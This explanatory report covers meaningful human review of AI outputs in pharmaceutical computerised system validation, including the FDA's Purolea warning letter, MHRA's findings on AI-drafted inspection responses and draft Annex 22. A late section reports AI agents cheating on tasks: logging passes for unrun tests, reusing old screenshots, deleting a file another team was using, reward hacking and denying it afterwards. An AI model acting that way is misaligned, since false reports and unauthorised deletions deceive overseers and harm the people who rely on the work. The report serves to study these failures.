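# Meaningful human review of AI outputs in computerised system validation

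## What is computerised system validation, and where does AI enter it?

Computerised system validation means producing documented evidence that a computerised system is fit for its intended use and remains so. Intended use is the specific task a company relies on the system to perform, in a described process and with described inputs. Makers of medicines and medical devices validate the software that controls their production lines, holds their laboratory results and tracks their complaints, because a fault in it can let a defective product reach patients unnoticed. AI now drafts some of the validation evidence and makes recommendations inside some of these systems. Companies expect a qualified person to review its output in both roles.

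The duty to validate comes from a set of rules that the industry calls GxP. "GP" stands for good practice and "x" for the field, as in good manufacturing practice (GMP), good clinical practice (GCP) for trials and good distribution practice for wholesalers. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011) is the part of the EU's GMP guide that deals with software. Under it, a company should validate each application and qualify the infrastructure it runs on. Replacing a manual task with a computer must not reduce product quality or increase the overall risk of the process.

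European inspectors and PIC/S (the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which links national inspectorates) issued a draft replacement for that annex in July 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April 2026 that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. The 2011 text defines a computerised system as hardware and software. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, also includes the trained people who perform the function and the procedures they follow. On that reading, a person who reviews AI outputs is part of the system.

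### One system, from requirement to release

Suppose a tablet manufacturer buys a laboratory information management system (LIMS), the software a quality control laboratory uses to register samples, collect test results and compare them with the product's limits. The company releases batches based partly on those results. The World Health Organization (WHO) described the usual course of such a project in a 2019 guideline.

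The project starts with a validation protocol, an approved plan that fixes the scope, the roles, the approach to risk, the acceptance criteria and the conditions for release. Next the company writes its user requirements specification (URS), a list of what it needs the system to do in its own process, phrased specifically enough that somebody can test each item. One item on the list reads:

> URS-042: The system records every change to a test result with user, old and new value, time and reason, and no user can edit that record.

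This record is an audit trail, a secure, time-stamped, computer-generated account of who created, changed or deleted what, when and why. Without it, an analyst could change a failing result to a passing one and leave no trace. PIC/S would ask for nearly the same in any GMP system where users can change data.

The company then assesses the risk of each requirement by asking what would happen to patients, products or data if the function failed. URS-042 ranks high. A requirement about the layout of a printed sample label might also rank high if a misread label could lead to a mix-up. A requirement about the colour of a menu would not. The risk determines how much testing each function gets.

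Next, a functional specification describes how the LIMS will meet each user requirement, and a configuration specification records the chosen settings. For URS-042, these include the audit trail settings and the roles that may change them. Before formal testing, the company finalises the software and these documents and places them under change control. Under this procedure, it assesses, approves, tests and records each change before the change takes effect.

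Testing usually has three stages. Installation qualification checks that the company has installed and configured the LIMS as specified. In operational qualification, testers try the functions across their expected operating range and enter out-of-range or nonsensical values to see how the system responds. Performance qualification, which includes acceptance testing by users, checks that trained staff can do their real work with the system under their own procedures. At each stage, testers follow written test cases, which give the starting conditions, steps and expected result, and they keep evidence such as screenshots. Every test case must trace back to a requirement or specification to count towards the validation.

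When a test's actual result differs from the expected one, or when a tester departs from the protocol, the team records a deviation and resolves it before the next stage begins, with effort that matches the risk. If the deviation is significant, somebody has to find the root cause and work out whether it affects product quality, patient safety or data. The formal response to that cause is a corrective and preventive action (CAPA), and under the draft annex the company would also have to verify that the CAPA worked.

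The validation report closes the project. In it, the company compares the results with the acceptance criteria, justifies accepting or rejecting each deviation, and concludes whether the validation succeeded. WHO expects the company to deal with open issues, then approve the report, then release the system. The PIC/S draft allows conditional approval with issues still open, provided that a documented assessment rules out any effect on product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

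The LIMS keeps changing after release. The vendor ships updates, the laboratory connects a new instrument, and an administrator redefines a role. Each change goes through change control, and a significant one requires repeating part of the testing. Periodic reviews check whether small changes have together made the system different from the one that was validated.

The quality unit, the part of the company with authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and products, oversees all of this. The law requires American drug makers to have one. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, a section of the online Code of Federal Regulations, also gives the unit authority to review production records to make sure that they contain no errors or that somebody has fully investigated any that occurred. In a validation project, the quality unit typically approves the protocol and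 the report, and no release goes ahead without its approval. PIC/S's *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021) recommends that the head of the unit have direct access to senior management.

### Data integrity, GAMP 5 and software assurance

Inspectors judge records, including test results in the LIMS and the validation documents about it, by nine qualities known as ALCOA+. PIC/S explains the first five. An attributable record shows which person or system did the task and when, and a legible one can be understood without guessing. A contemporaneous record is made while the event takes place and includes what influenced a decision at that time. An original record is the first capture of the information, and an accurate one is true. The plus sign adds complete, consistent, enduring and available, so that years later an inspector can still open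 the record and reconstruct what happened. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* applies the same nine words to GxP records generally. URS-042 largely rewrites "attributable" as a software function. Validation alone does not secure these qualities. PIC/S warns that data in a validated system can still be lost or altered by accident or malice, so the system also needs administrative controls, physical controls and trained users.

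Regulators set these aims and leave much of the method to industry. The best-known method is GAMP 5, a non-binding guide from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), whose second edition appeared in July 2022. *What You Need to Know About GAMP® 5 Guide, 2nd Edition* (Wyn and Clark, 2023), written for ISPE, explains that the framework stayed the same, but the new edition puts more weight on critical thinking by people who know the process and less on filling in templates. A company should scale its work to the system's impact, complexity and novelty. The software categories, which run from standard products to custom code, are now treated as a continuum and are only one factor among several. The guide also encourages exploratory testing without a script, accepts records in software tools in place of formal documents, and has a new appendix on AI and machine learning.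 European Pharmaceutical Review's *GAMP 5 update* quotes the preface's reason for the changes, which is that rigid, compliance-based approaches may do nothing to manage the actual risk to product and patient.

Computer software assurance grew out of dissatisfaction with traditional validation, in which companies tested and verified software at every stage of development and often produced much the same amount of documentation whatever the system did. The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), describes a risk-based way to establish and maintain confidence that software is fit for its intended use. The FDA calls the approach "least-burdensome", meaning that a company does no more validation than the risk requires. The company can use unscripted tests, continuous monitoring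 and work that the supplier has already done. The non-binding guidance covers software that device makers use in production and quality management, including AI tools, but not software that is itself a medical device. *AI validation in pharma*, an overview by the consultancy EY, contrasts software assurance with a documentation-heavy European tradition. The difference is probably more in habit than in rules, because the European Commission has tied the extent of validation to a documented risk assessment since 2011.

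As validation teams produce less unnecessary paperwork, more depends on the judgement of whoever decides what to test and whether the evidence is good enough. At the same time, people can now use AI to produce very convincing paperwork with almost no effort.

### The two uses of AI

In the first use, AI drafts or executes validation artifacts, which are the controlled items that a validation project produces, such as requirements, risk assessments, test cases and reports. *Building Trust In AI For Computerized System Validation* (Henrichmann and O'Connell, 2026), an interview with the chair of the steering committee behind GAMP, describes how this works. The tool takes in an approved requirement, the specifications, the risk assessment, the system's configuration and the company's templates. Earlier validation packages and the defect history help it match the way the company works. It then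 drafts a test case with preconditions, steps, expected results, acceptance criteria and a list of the evidence to capture. According to the interview, the uses that already work include first drafts of test scripts, consistency checks and comparisons of large document sets. As of September 2026, the interviewee knew of no system that could plan and carry out a whole validation independently.

Suppose the AI drafts a test for URS-042 in which the tester logs in as an analyst, changes a test result, opens the audit trail and confirms that an entry has appeared. The format is right, the requirement number is included, and the steps will run. But the test would also pass on a LIMS that left out the old value or the reason, or that let a user edit the entry afterwards, so it provides no evidence for most of what URS-042 requires.

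In the second use, AI works inside a validated system and makes recommendations about live records. For example, a refrigerator holding stability samples runs warm for four hours. An analyst describes the event in the company's quality software, and the AI proposes classifying it as a minor deviation. A person accepts or changes the proposal. If the deviation was major and the person accepts "minor", the investigation that should have followed may never start.

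An undetected error in a test case leaves a gap in the evidence for the LIMS, and a defect the test misses can affect every result the laboratory records until someone finds it. An undetected error in a classification affects one event and perhaps one batch, although a model with a systematic weakness will repeat the mistake. The reviewer can check the test case against an approved requirement, but needs the facts of the event, here the temperature log and the stability data, to judge the classification.

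The FDA guidance similarly separates software that directly automates production or quality processes from software that supports them, such as tools for testing other software, and treats both as part of production or the quality system. A deviation classifier fits the first description, and a test-drafting tool comes closest to the second. A single project can also combine both uses. EY proposes using one AI to generate thousands of questions for another and score the answers. An expert would set the expected results beforehand and check the report at the end.

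European regulators have not settled how far they will allow either use. PIC/S's draft of a new annex on AI would keep large language models out of critical GMP applications. For other applications, it would make qualified staff responsible for checking that the outputs suit their intended use, which the draft calls a human-in-the-loop. After objections to the exclusion, the European Medicines Agency heard expert evidence on generative AI in the summer of 2026 at its *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026).

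### Meaningful and nominal review

A signature on a test case shows who approved it, when and in what capacity, but not whether the approval made any difference. Nominal review leaves a signature but would have let the same errors through had nobody looked. In meaningful review, the reviewer has the competence, evidence, time and authority to find an error and stop it, and the company has measured the reviewer's success at doing so.

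If an AI drafts 200 test cases and ten have a gap as serious as the one in the URS-042 test, all ten will go into use unless someone reviews them. Two reviewers could produce identical signature pages but catch different numbers of these errors. One might spend two days on the package, improve the wording of sixty test cases and pass all ten faulty ones. For those errors, the review was nominal, however diligent it looks in the version history. The other might find seven of the ten and send them back, which is a detection rate of 70 percent, while the other three go into use.

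Each condition in the definition rules out a familiar way for review to fail. An expert who sees the drafted test but not the text of URS-042 lacks evidence, as does a deviation reviewer who sees the proposed "minor" classification but not the temperature log. A reviewer with ten minutes for the whole package lacks time. A reviewer who notices the gap but cannot delay approval can only leave a comment.

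Most companies would find the measurement requirement the hardest to meet. Henrichmann and O'Connell warn that a human signature "is not automatically a detection control", and that many organisations never count how many errors their reviewers catch and miss. Their reviewers may well be good, but a review that finds nothing leaves the same record whether the material had no errors or the reviewer missed them all, so these companies cannot tell which happened.

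## What do regulators ask of the person who reviews an AI output?

Regulators have so far written more about who must review an AI output than about how well they must review it. The US FDA wants an authorised member of the quality unit to clear the output. British inspectors expect experienced people to check the content and someone with authority to sign it. A European draft, not yet in force, would in some cases also have the company monitor the reviewer's performance.

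### The Purolea warning letter

On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter (its formal notice of significant violations) to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), the agency had never before cited a drug maker for improper reliance on AI.

The letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), follows an inspection in October 2025. The firm told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug product specifications, procedures and master production records, which are the standing instructions for making each batch. The firm had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with good manufacturing practice, and FDA cited that failure under 21 CFR 211.22(c). The FDA Group's *FDA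 Warning Letter Breakdown* explains that this rule requires the quality unit to review and approve all procedures and specifications. The rule does not mention AI and would also have applied if a consultant had written the documents.

Purolea had also shipped its products without process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it. Careful reading of the agent's documents might not have revealed the omission. A reviewer can find a wrong limit in a specification by checking it, but to notice that the AI has left out a duty, the reviewer has to know from another source that the duty exists. Validation teams face the same problem when an AI drafts 200 test cases and omits one requirement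 altogether, because someone who reads only the test cases cannot tell that the requirement is missing.

FDA then said that if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for manufacturing compliance, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This requirement is broader than the citation, which concerned documents that the quality unit had to approve anyway. FDA based it mainly on the part of the drug statute that treats a product as adulterated when its manufacture does not conform to good practice.

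The AI section takes up three paragraphs of a long letter. Investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in the facility, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable, and it did not adequately test ingredients at high risk of containing a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. It also sold unapproved products for shingles and genital herpes. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter.

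James Boiani, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, considers the letter a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved. That seems right. The case establishes that a company may not skip the review, but gives little guidance on how FDA would judge a quality unit that reviewed AI-drafted documents and missed the errors. FDA did not specify how long a review should take, what evidence the reviewer needs or what record to keep.

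Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, later repeated the demand in slightly stronger terms. He called AI a legitimate aid but said that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear its output before anybody acts on it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). The agency will treat over-reliance as a violation. Davis has since become the centre's permanent director (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*).

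The word "expert" could cause difficulty in a validation project because the quality unit's approver may know the regulations well but not know how a laboratory system stores its audit trail. In that case, the company probably needs two people, one who understands the system and checks the draft, and one from the quality unit who confirms that the check was adequate and then approves the document.

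### Invented references in replies to British inspectors

After a GxP inspection in the United Kingdom, a company must respond to the deficiencies that inspectors found and explain how it will correct them. Some companies now draft these responses with AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) described responses it had received in *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses*, posted on 29 June 2026. Some referred to MHRA guidance that does not exist, and others cited regulatory frameworks that did not fit the case. One was more than 90 pages long and did not address the deficiencies.

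The agency gave most detail on an AI-generated response to a serious deficiency that affected patient safety. The response contained non-existent references and inaccurate information. Staff from several disciplines had to review it and search the agency's previous guidance. The work took more than 20 hours instead of about four, which delayed the correction of serious failures.

A made-up reference is one of the easiest errors for a reviewer to catch, because the reviewer only has to try to open the document. If such references reached the regulator, probably nobody at the company tried to open the documents, regardless of who signed the response.

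MHRA does not object to AI drafting. It expects the following of every submission, however the company wrote it:

- The content is factually accurate, and others can verify it.
- People with appropriate experience have reviewed it technically.
- Someone with authority and accountability has signed it off.
- Evidence supports its factual claims.
- It suits the specific regulatory context.

These expectations cover competence, authority and evidence, three of the conditions for meaningful review. They do not cover time, and regulators do not ask a company to measure how many errors its reviewers find.

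The agency also listed the signs of inadequate verification that inspectors look for: false statements and references, generic language, missing detail about the organisation, regulations cited without an explanation of their relevance, terminology that changes between submissions, and long answers that avoid the subject. A validation reviewer could use much the same list. A test step such as "verify that the audit trail functions correctly" is generic, and a script that never names the laboratory's own user roles is missing detail about the organisation. But a document can show none of these signs and still be wrong, like the faulty test for URS-042.

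MHRA may reject a poor inspection response or return it for another attempt. It may also rate the company as higher risk when planning inspections, or refer the company to its Inspection Action Group. Making materially false statements to inspectors was already an offence. Companies can choose whether to disclose their use of AI. Those that do should identify the sections concerned and confirm that a person verified and approved them, and inspectors will count the disclosure in the company's favour. The post applies only to inspection responses, but inspectors who have learned to spot unverified text in them will presumably recognise it in validation reports too.

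### What draft Annex 22 would ask

PIC/S's *Annex 22* is the six-page European draft on AI in manufacturing. The inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, and FDA and MHRA took part as observers, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026). The draft covers machine learning models in critical applications, which it defines as those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The models must be static, so they do not keep learning during use, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

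Suppose the tablet manufacturer trains such a model on its old deviation reports to classify new deviations as minor or major. Under clause 3.1, a subject matter expert in the process is responsible for an adequate description of the model's intended use. The description covers the model's tasks, its inputs with their common and rare variations, and its known limitations. The company approves the description before acceptance testing starts. For the classifier, it would include which sites the reports come from and what kinds of events they describe.

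Under clause 4.2, a process expert also defines the acceptance criteria before testing. Clause 4.3 requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If analysts now recognise 90 of every 100 major deviations, a model that recognises 85 fails. The company therefore has to know how well its analysts perform, but Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the people whose work they want to automate.

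The model's test results also need a reviewer. Clause 8.2 requires someone to check which features of the data led the model to its decisions, as part of approving the results. For the classifier, the reviewer might find that it bases its severity ratings on the length of the report. Under Clause 9.2, the company sets a threshold for the model's confidence score and should consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. The draft does not specify who decides those cases, but a person is the obvious choice.

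Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover the human-in-the-loop, who in this case is the analyst using the output in daily work. Both apply where a model informs a person's decision and the company has put less effort into testing the model. The description of intended use must then include the operator's responsibility, and the company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". The company must also keep records and, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly it tested the model, may have to review or test every output under a procedure.

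In effect, the company can replace some evidence about the model with evidence about the person reviewing its outputs. A manufacturer that has tested its classifier on 2,000 well-chosen deviations may need little more than ordinary care from the analyst. If it tested only 50, it would have to show that the analyst reliably corrects the model's mistakes. (These numbers are illustrative, as the draft does not specify how much of one kind of evidence can replace the other.) In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari says the evidence about the person is harder to produce, because most teams have much more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

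Clause 3.3 comes close to requiring the measurement that meaningful review needs, but a company that took it literally could monitor how consistently its analysts behave without knowing what share of the AI's errors they catch. An analyst who accepted every proposal, for example, would be perfectly consistent and catch no errors.

Bhandari also describes a case in which people reviewed every output and still missed errors. A European company had built an AI tool that classified deviations and proposed CAPA content, and its quality team approved each classification. During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared results by site and found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the model gave low scores when words such as "sterile" were absent. Some of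 the events should have been rated high risk, although each classification had looked plausible to the people who approved it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before it uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train the model.

A proper description of intended use under clause 3.1, or a check under clause 8.2 of the words the model relied on, might have prevented this. The approvers saw one deviation at a time. Better training would have helped them only if it had taught them what a high-risk packaging deviation looks like, and even then the problem would have been easier to see in the pattern across the site than in a single deviation.

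### Should Europe exclude language models from critical uses?

The draft would exclude large language models, the kind of AI that drafts test cases, from critical applications. It excludes them both by name and because they can give different outputs for identical inputs, so configuring one to give repeatable answers would not avoid the exclusion. In non-critical applications, qualified staff always remain responsible for the outputs, and the trade in clause 3.3 cannot be used to reduce their role.

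The draft's glossary defines neither "critical" nor "direct impact", so it is unclear whether those terms cover test drafting. The impact of a drafted test case looks indirect, because the test case does not touch a product and a person approves it before anybody runs it. But if the test for URS-042 passes a system whose users can edit the audit trail, the integrity of every later test result is in doubt.

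EMA (2026) told industry representatives in February that the consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. According to Paris, many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies and preferred to judge each use by its criticality and controls. In its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, ISPE, the engineering society behind GAMP, asked the drafters to make clear that quality risk management applies to AI.

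Drapeau gives the most detailed account of why language models fit the draft badly. Section 6 requires test data that was not used to develop the model, but a company cannot demonstrate this if it has never seen the huge collection of text the model was trained on. A language model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the answer. The probability that the model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so a threshold for "undecided" may not work. A supplier that hosts the model can also change it without the company's knowledge, which prevents the company from applying change control.

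These objections are stronger than the one about identical outputs. Pharmaceutical companies already control processes that vary, including biological assays and the work of their own staff, by measuring the variation and monitoring it. Repeatability is also a weak guarantee, since a deterministic classifier with the packaging site's blind spot would make the same mistake every time. With a hosted language model, test results from March may no longer describe the model in use in June. A company could reduce that problem by locking the model version or hosting the model itself, but it would still not know what was in the training data.

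Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said in an interview that the drafters would consider basing the rules on a model's impact on patients and products, and on how a company can reduce the risk, rather than on the type of model (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*). They held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with expert presentations on the first day and a closed review by the drafting group on the second. In the questions published in *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA asked how reliably guardrails (technical limits on what a model can do or output) can prevent or contain fabricated data, and what human oversight companies still need once guardrails are in place. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

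Drapeau expects the exclusion to soften because regulators would be unlikely to spend two days on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to reconsider. That is plausible, but the question about decisions that no safeguard could make acceptable suggests that EMA may keep the exclusion for some uses.

### Which texts are in force

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, when Bhandari's article appeared. According to EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors aim to give the European Commission final texts of Annex 22, the revised Annex 11 on computerised systems, and the chapter on documentation in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission must then publish them. PIC/S (2026) revised its own GMP guide in September, but the change it announced concerned Annex 19, on reference and retention samples.

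The 2011 version of Annex 11 is still in force in the EU, and it has no provisions on AI. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but inspectors cannot cite it. Both final texts could be published within weeks, and the language-model exclusion is the part most likely to change. The updates will apply only to human medicines, because veterinary medicines have had their own EU manufacturing rules since July 2026.

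In January 2026, EMA and FDA agreed on ten voluntary principles for AI in medicines, including a clear context of use, expertise from several disciplines, data governance, and management over the whole life cycle. FDA's announcement, carried by EIN Presswire as *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, presents them as points that industry "can consider". The first is "human-centric by design", which in.gr's *10 αρχές καλής χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης στα φάρμακα* (2026) describes as alignment with ethical and human-centred values. That wording does not oblige anyone to review a particular output. The second principle is more useful for planning a review because it makes validation and oversight proportionate to the context of use and the model's risk. ISPE's 2025 GAMP guide on AI is also industry guidance without legal force.

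### Does "any output" mean every output?

In a letter, FDA told Purolea that its quality unit must clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. A National Law Review article calls this the most consequential statement in the letter and asks how much review it requires. If a person has to check everything in full, a company loses much of the time it hoped to save. The article suggests that a "reasonable basis" standard, which would require less review for tools that proved more reliable in validation, could encourage innovation. FDA has not adopted such a standard.

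The wording favours the strict reading. "Any" allows no exception for low risk or a good record. Davis repeated it in May and added that clearance must come before anybody acts on the output. Taken literally, the wording would also cover an AI tool that corrects spelling in a procedure.

Other FDA statements suggest that oversight should be proportionate to risk. The agency had agreed to risk-based oversight with EMA only three months before the letter, and its software assurance guidance scales validation effort to risk. Kiang, an FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI*, said that the work needed to establish a model's credibility depends on the consequence of the decision and on the model's influence over it. But Kiang was speaking about work done before a company integrates a model into manufacturing, and said that the quality unit remains in control of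 how the output is used afterwards. These statements support less testing for a low-risk tool more clearly than they support leaving its outputs unreviewed.

FDA has answered whether a person must clear an AI output, but not how closely that person must examine it. Separating these two questions resolves part of the dispute. Nothing in the letter prevents a quality unit from clearing all 200 drafted test cases while spending two minutes on the colour of a menu and an hour on URS-042. For procedures and specifications, the strict reading adds little work because the quality unit had to approve them long before AI.

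The required level of review is harder to determine for recommendations inside a live system. Suppose the deviation classifier handles 1,000 events a month and has made very few errors in a year. The company wants its quality unit to check a sample of 100 and let the other classifications take effect. A European company might be able to justify this under draft clause 10.5 if it had tested the model thoroughly, because the clause treats review of every output as something that the circumstances "may imply". In the United States, 900 recommendations a month would take effect without the clearance that FDA described to Purolea.

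The warning letter to Purolea was addressed to one firm and does not have the force of a regulation. Purolea also had no working quality system that could have justified a lighter demand from FDA, so a better-run company might persuade the agency that sampling is adequate. However, the lawyers note that quality staff have little incentive to try while they could be held responsible for a violation. The lawyers hope FDA's planned guidance will clarify what the agency expects of human reviewers. Until then, an American drug maker that replaces individual clearance with sampling is taking a legal risk, even if its error rates are very low.

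## Why do qualified reviewers approve AI outputs that are wrong?

A quality unit could clear every AI output, as FDA told Purolea to do, and still approve many of the errors. In experiments, doctors who received wrong AI advice made worse diagnoses, even after a course on evaluating AI output critically. Reviewers miss errors partly because many can't be seen in the output itself, and partly because people read less critically when the material is long, well written and usually right.

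### The errors to be caught

The best-known errors are invented facts and references. A drafted test for the tablet manufacturer's LIMS might send the tester to a nonexistent menu or cite a section missing from the supplier's manual. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.1 percent of the requirements a language model wrote from the source code of two applications were hallucinated. In *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025), six practitioners from three companies rated 351 test cases. A model simply asked for tests added unsupported steps more often than one that first mapped the possible paths through the task. A survey, *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), found no benchmark for hallucination in test cases, so there is no general error rate to quote.

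Running a test exposes some of these errors. For example, a tester who cannot find an invented menu will report the problem. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only about half of the software tests generated by a plainly prompted model passed, and the failures were often due to invalid code. Such failures waste time but seldom go unnoticed. An invented limit is more dangerous because the test step that contains it still runs.

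Omissions do not stop a test from running either. If a result in the LIMS can be approved, rejected or awaiting approval, drafted tests that cover only approved and rejected results will still run. *From What to How* (2026) describes the same gap in acceptance tests for ordinary software, where the model wrote tests for confirmed and cancelled items but consistently left out pending ones. Omissions may also be the most common error in some kinds of AI writing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of tools that draft clinical notes from consultations, in which omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors.

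Other tests run and pass without testing the requirement. The draft test for URS-042, for example, only confirms that an audit trail entry has appeared. Software researchers measure this weakness by putting small deliberate faults into a program and counting how many the tests detect. In an extreme example from *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), AI-written tests ran every line and branch of a function but detected only 4 percent of the faults.

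A test can even encode a fault as the expected result. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, put faults into 145 past code changes from three open-source projects. They gave a model the faulty code, asked it for tests, and ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. A good test would fail on the faulty code and pass on the correct code, but only 2.4 to 4.8 percent did so, depending on the project. Between 8 and 17 percent did the reverse, so they would start failing when somebody fixed the fault. Another 41 to 70 percent passed on both versions and so could not detect the fault. The rest failed on both.

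These rates come from one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and from faults that the projects' own tests had already missed, so they do not predict how a current validation tool would perform. But the same mistake could easily occur in validation. The model worked out the expected results from what the software did, because nobody had told it what the software should do. A validation tool that reads the LIMS configuration alongside the requirement could do the same. If an administrator has left the "reason" field out of the audit trail, the tool may leave it out of the expected result too, and the test will pass. If a later test compares the whole audit trail entry with that expected result, it will fail once the configuration is corrected. In the three projects, 83 to 91 percent of the tests that enforced a fault still did so at the end of the period studied.

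Reviewers sometimes approve a wrong output because it accurately follows a flawed source. Henrichmann and O'Connell give the example of a requirement that states only that the system shall have an audit trail. An AI will write a plausible test to confirm that one exists, without pointing out that somebody should also check whether it is complete and whether users can alter it. A reviewer who compares the test with the requirement will find that they agree. To catch the error, the reviewer has to question a document that the company has already approved. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) similarly reports that, at an IT consultancy, the completeness and precision of AI-drafted specifications depended heavily on the material the model received.

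AI can also write vague requirements. Korn and colleagues found that 24.5 percent of their generated requirements had "requirements smells", signs of poor quality such as the terms "sufficient" or "where possible". The evaluators were doctoral students with experience in requirements engineering, but their agreement about these defects was fair at best. Whether a vague requirement passes review may therefore depend on who reviews it.

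Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, can also report work they have not done. An agent that has to execute 200 test scripts might record a pass for a script it never ran, or attach a screenshot from an earlier run. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent.

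Cheating here covers more than false reports. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark (confidence interval 1.2 to 7.8 percent) but 11 percent on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A company therefore cannot apply a published rate to its own scripts. It should not dismiss a low rate either, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan notes in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

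An agent's instructions can also encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A validation team gives an agent much the same message if it accepts work as finished once every test passes. Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated is a poor check. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated. When asked, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

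### Are omissions harder to see than false statements?

A reviewer can catch a false statement by looking it up, but can notice an omission, as in the Purolea case, only if they already know what should be there.

Fox and colleagues found that AI models that check other models' work detect omissions much less reliably than added or altered statements. They introduced a single known error into each of a set of clinical notes and measured whether the checking model scored the flawed note below the intact one. On this measure, 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

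The evidence on people is less clear. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, says that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. However, Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and others in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the false statements. Experienced physicians may know roughly what a note should contain, which would give them a list to check against. If so, a validation reviewer who knows laboratory systems well should have a similar advantage over one who does not. But the more important result for validation is that the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

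Experts may also disagree about whether a gap matters, even after someone points it out. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately judged 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. Validation reviewers have a firmer standard, at least when the requirement is well written. URS-042 lists what each audit trail entry must contain, so a reviewer can check a drafted test against that list item by item. But no such list exists for the facts an AI should include when it describes a deviation.

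### How the reviewer's attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when contrary evidence is available. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. An analyst who accepts the AI's rating of "minor" for the warm refrigerator while the temperature log is open in another window has followed incorrect advice. If the AI also lists the affected samples but leaves one out, the analyst may not check whether the list is complete.

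One explanation is that people with several things to do pay less attention to whatever the machine appears to be handling. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) draws this explanation from research on aviation, medicine and the military. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Most approval systems likewise make rejecting an output harder than accepting it. Accepting a drafted test case takes a click and a password, but rejecting it means writing a comment, waiting for a new version and reviewing it again.

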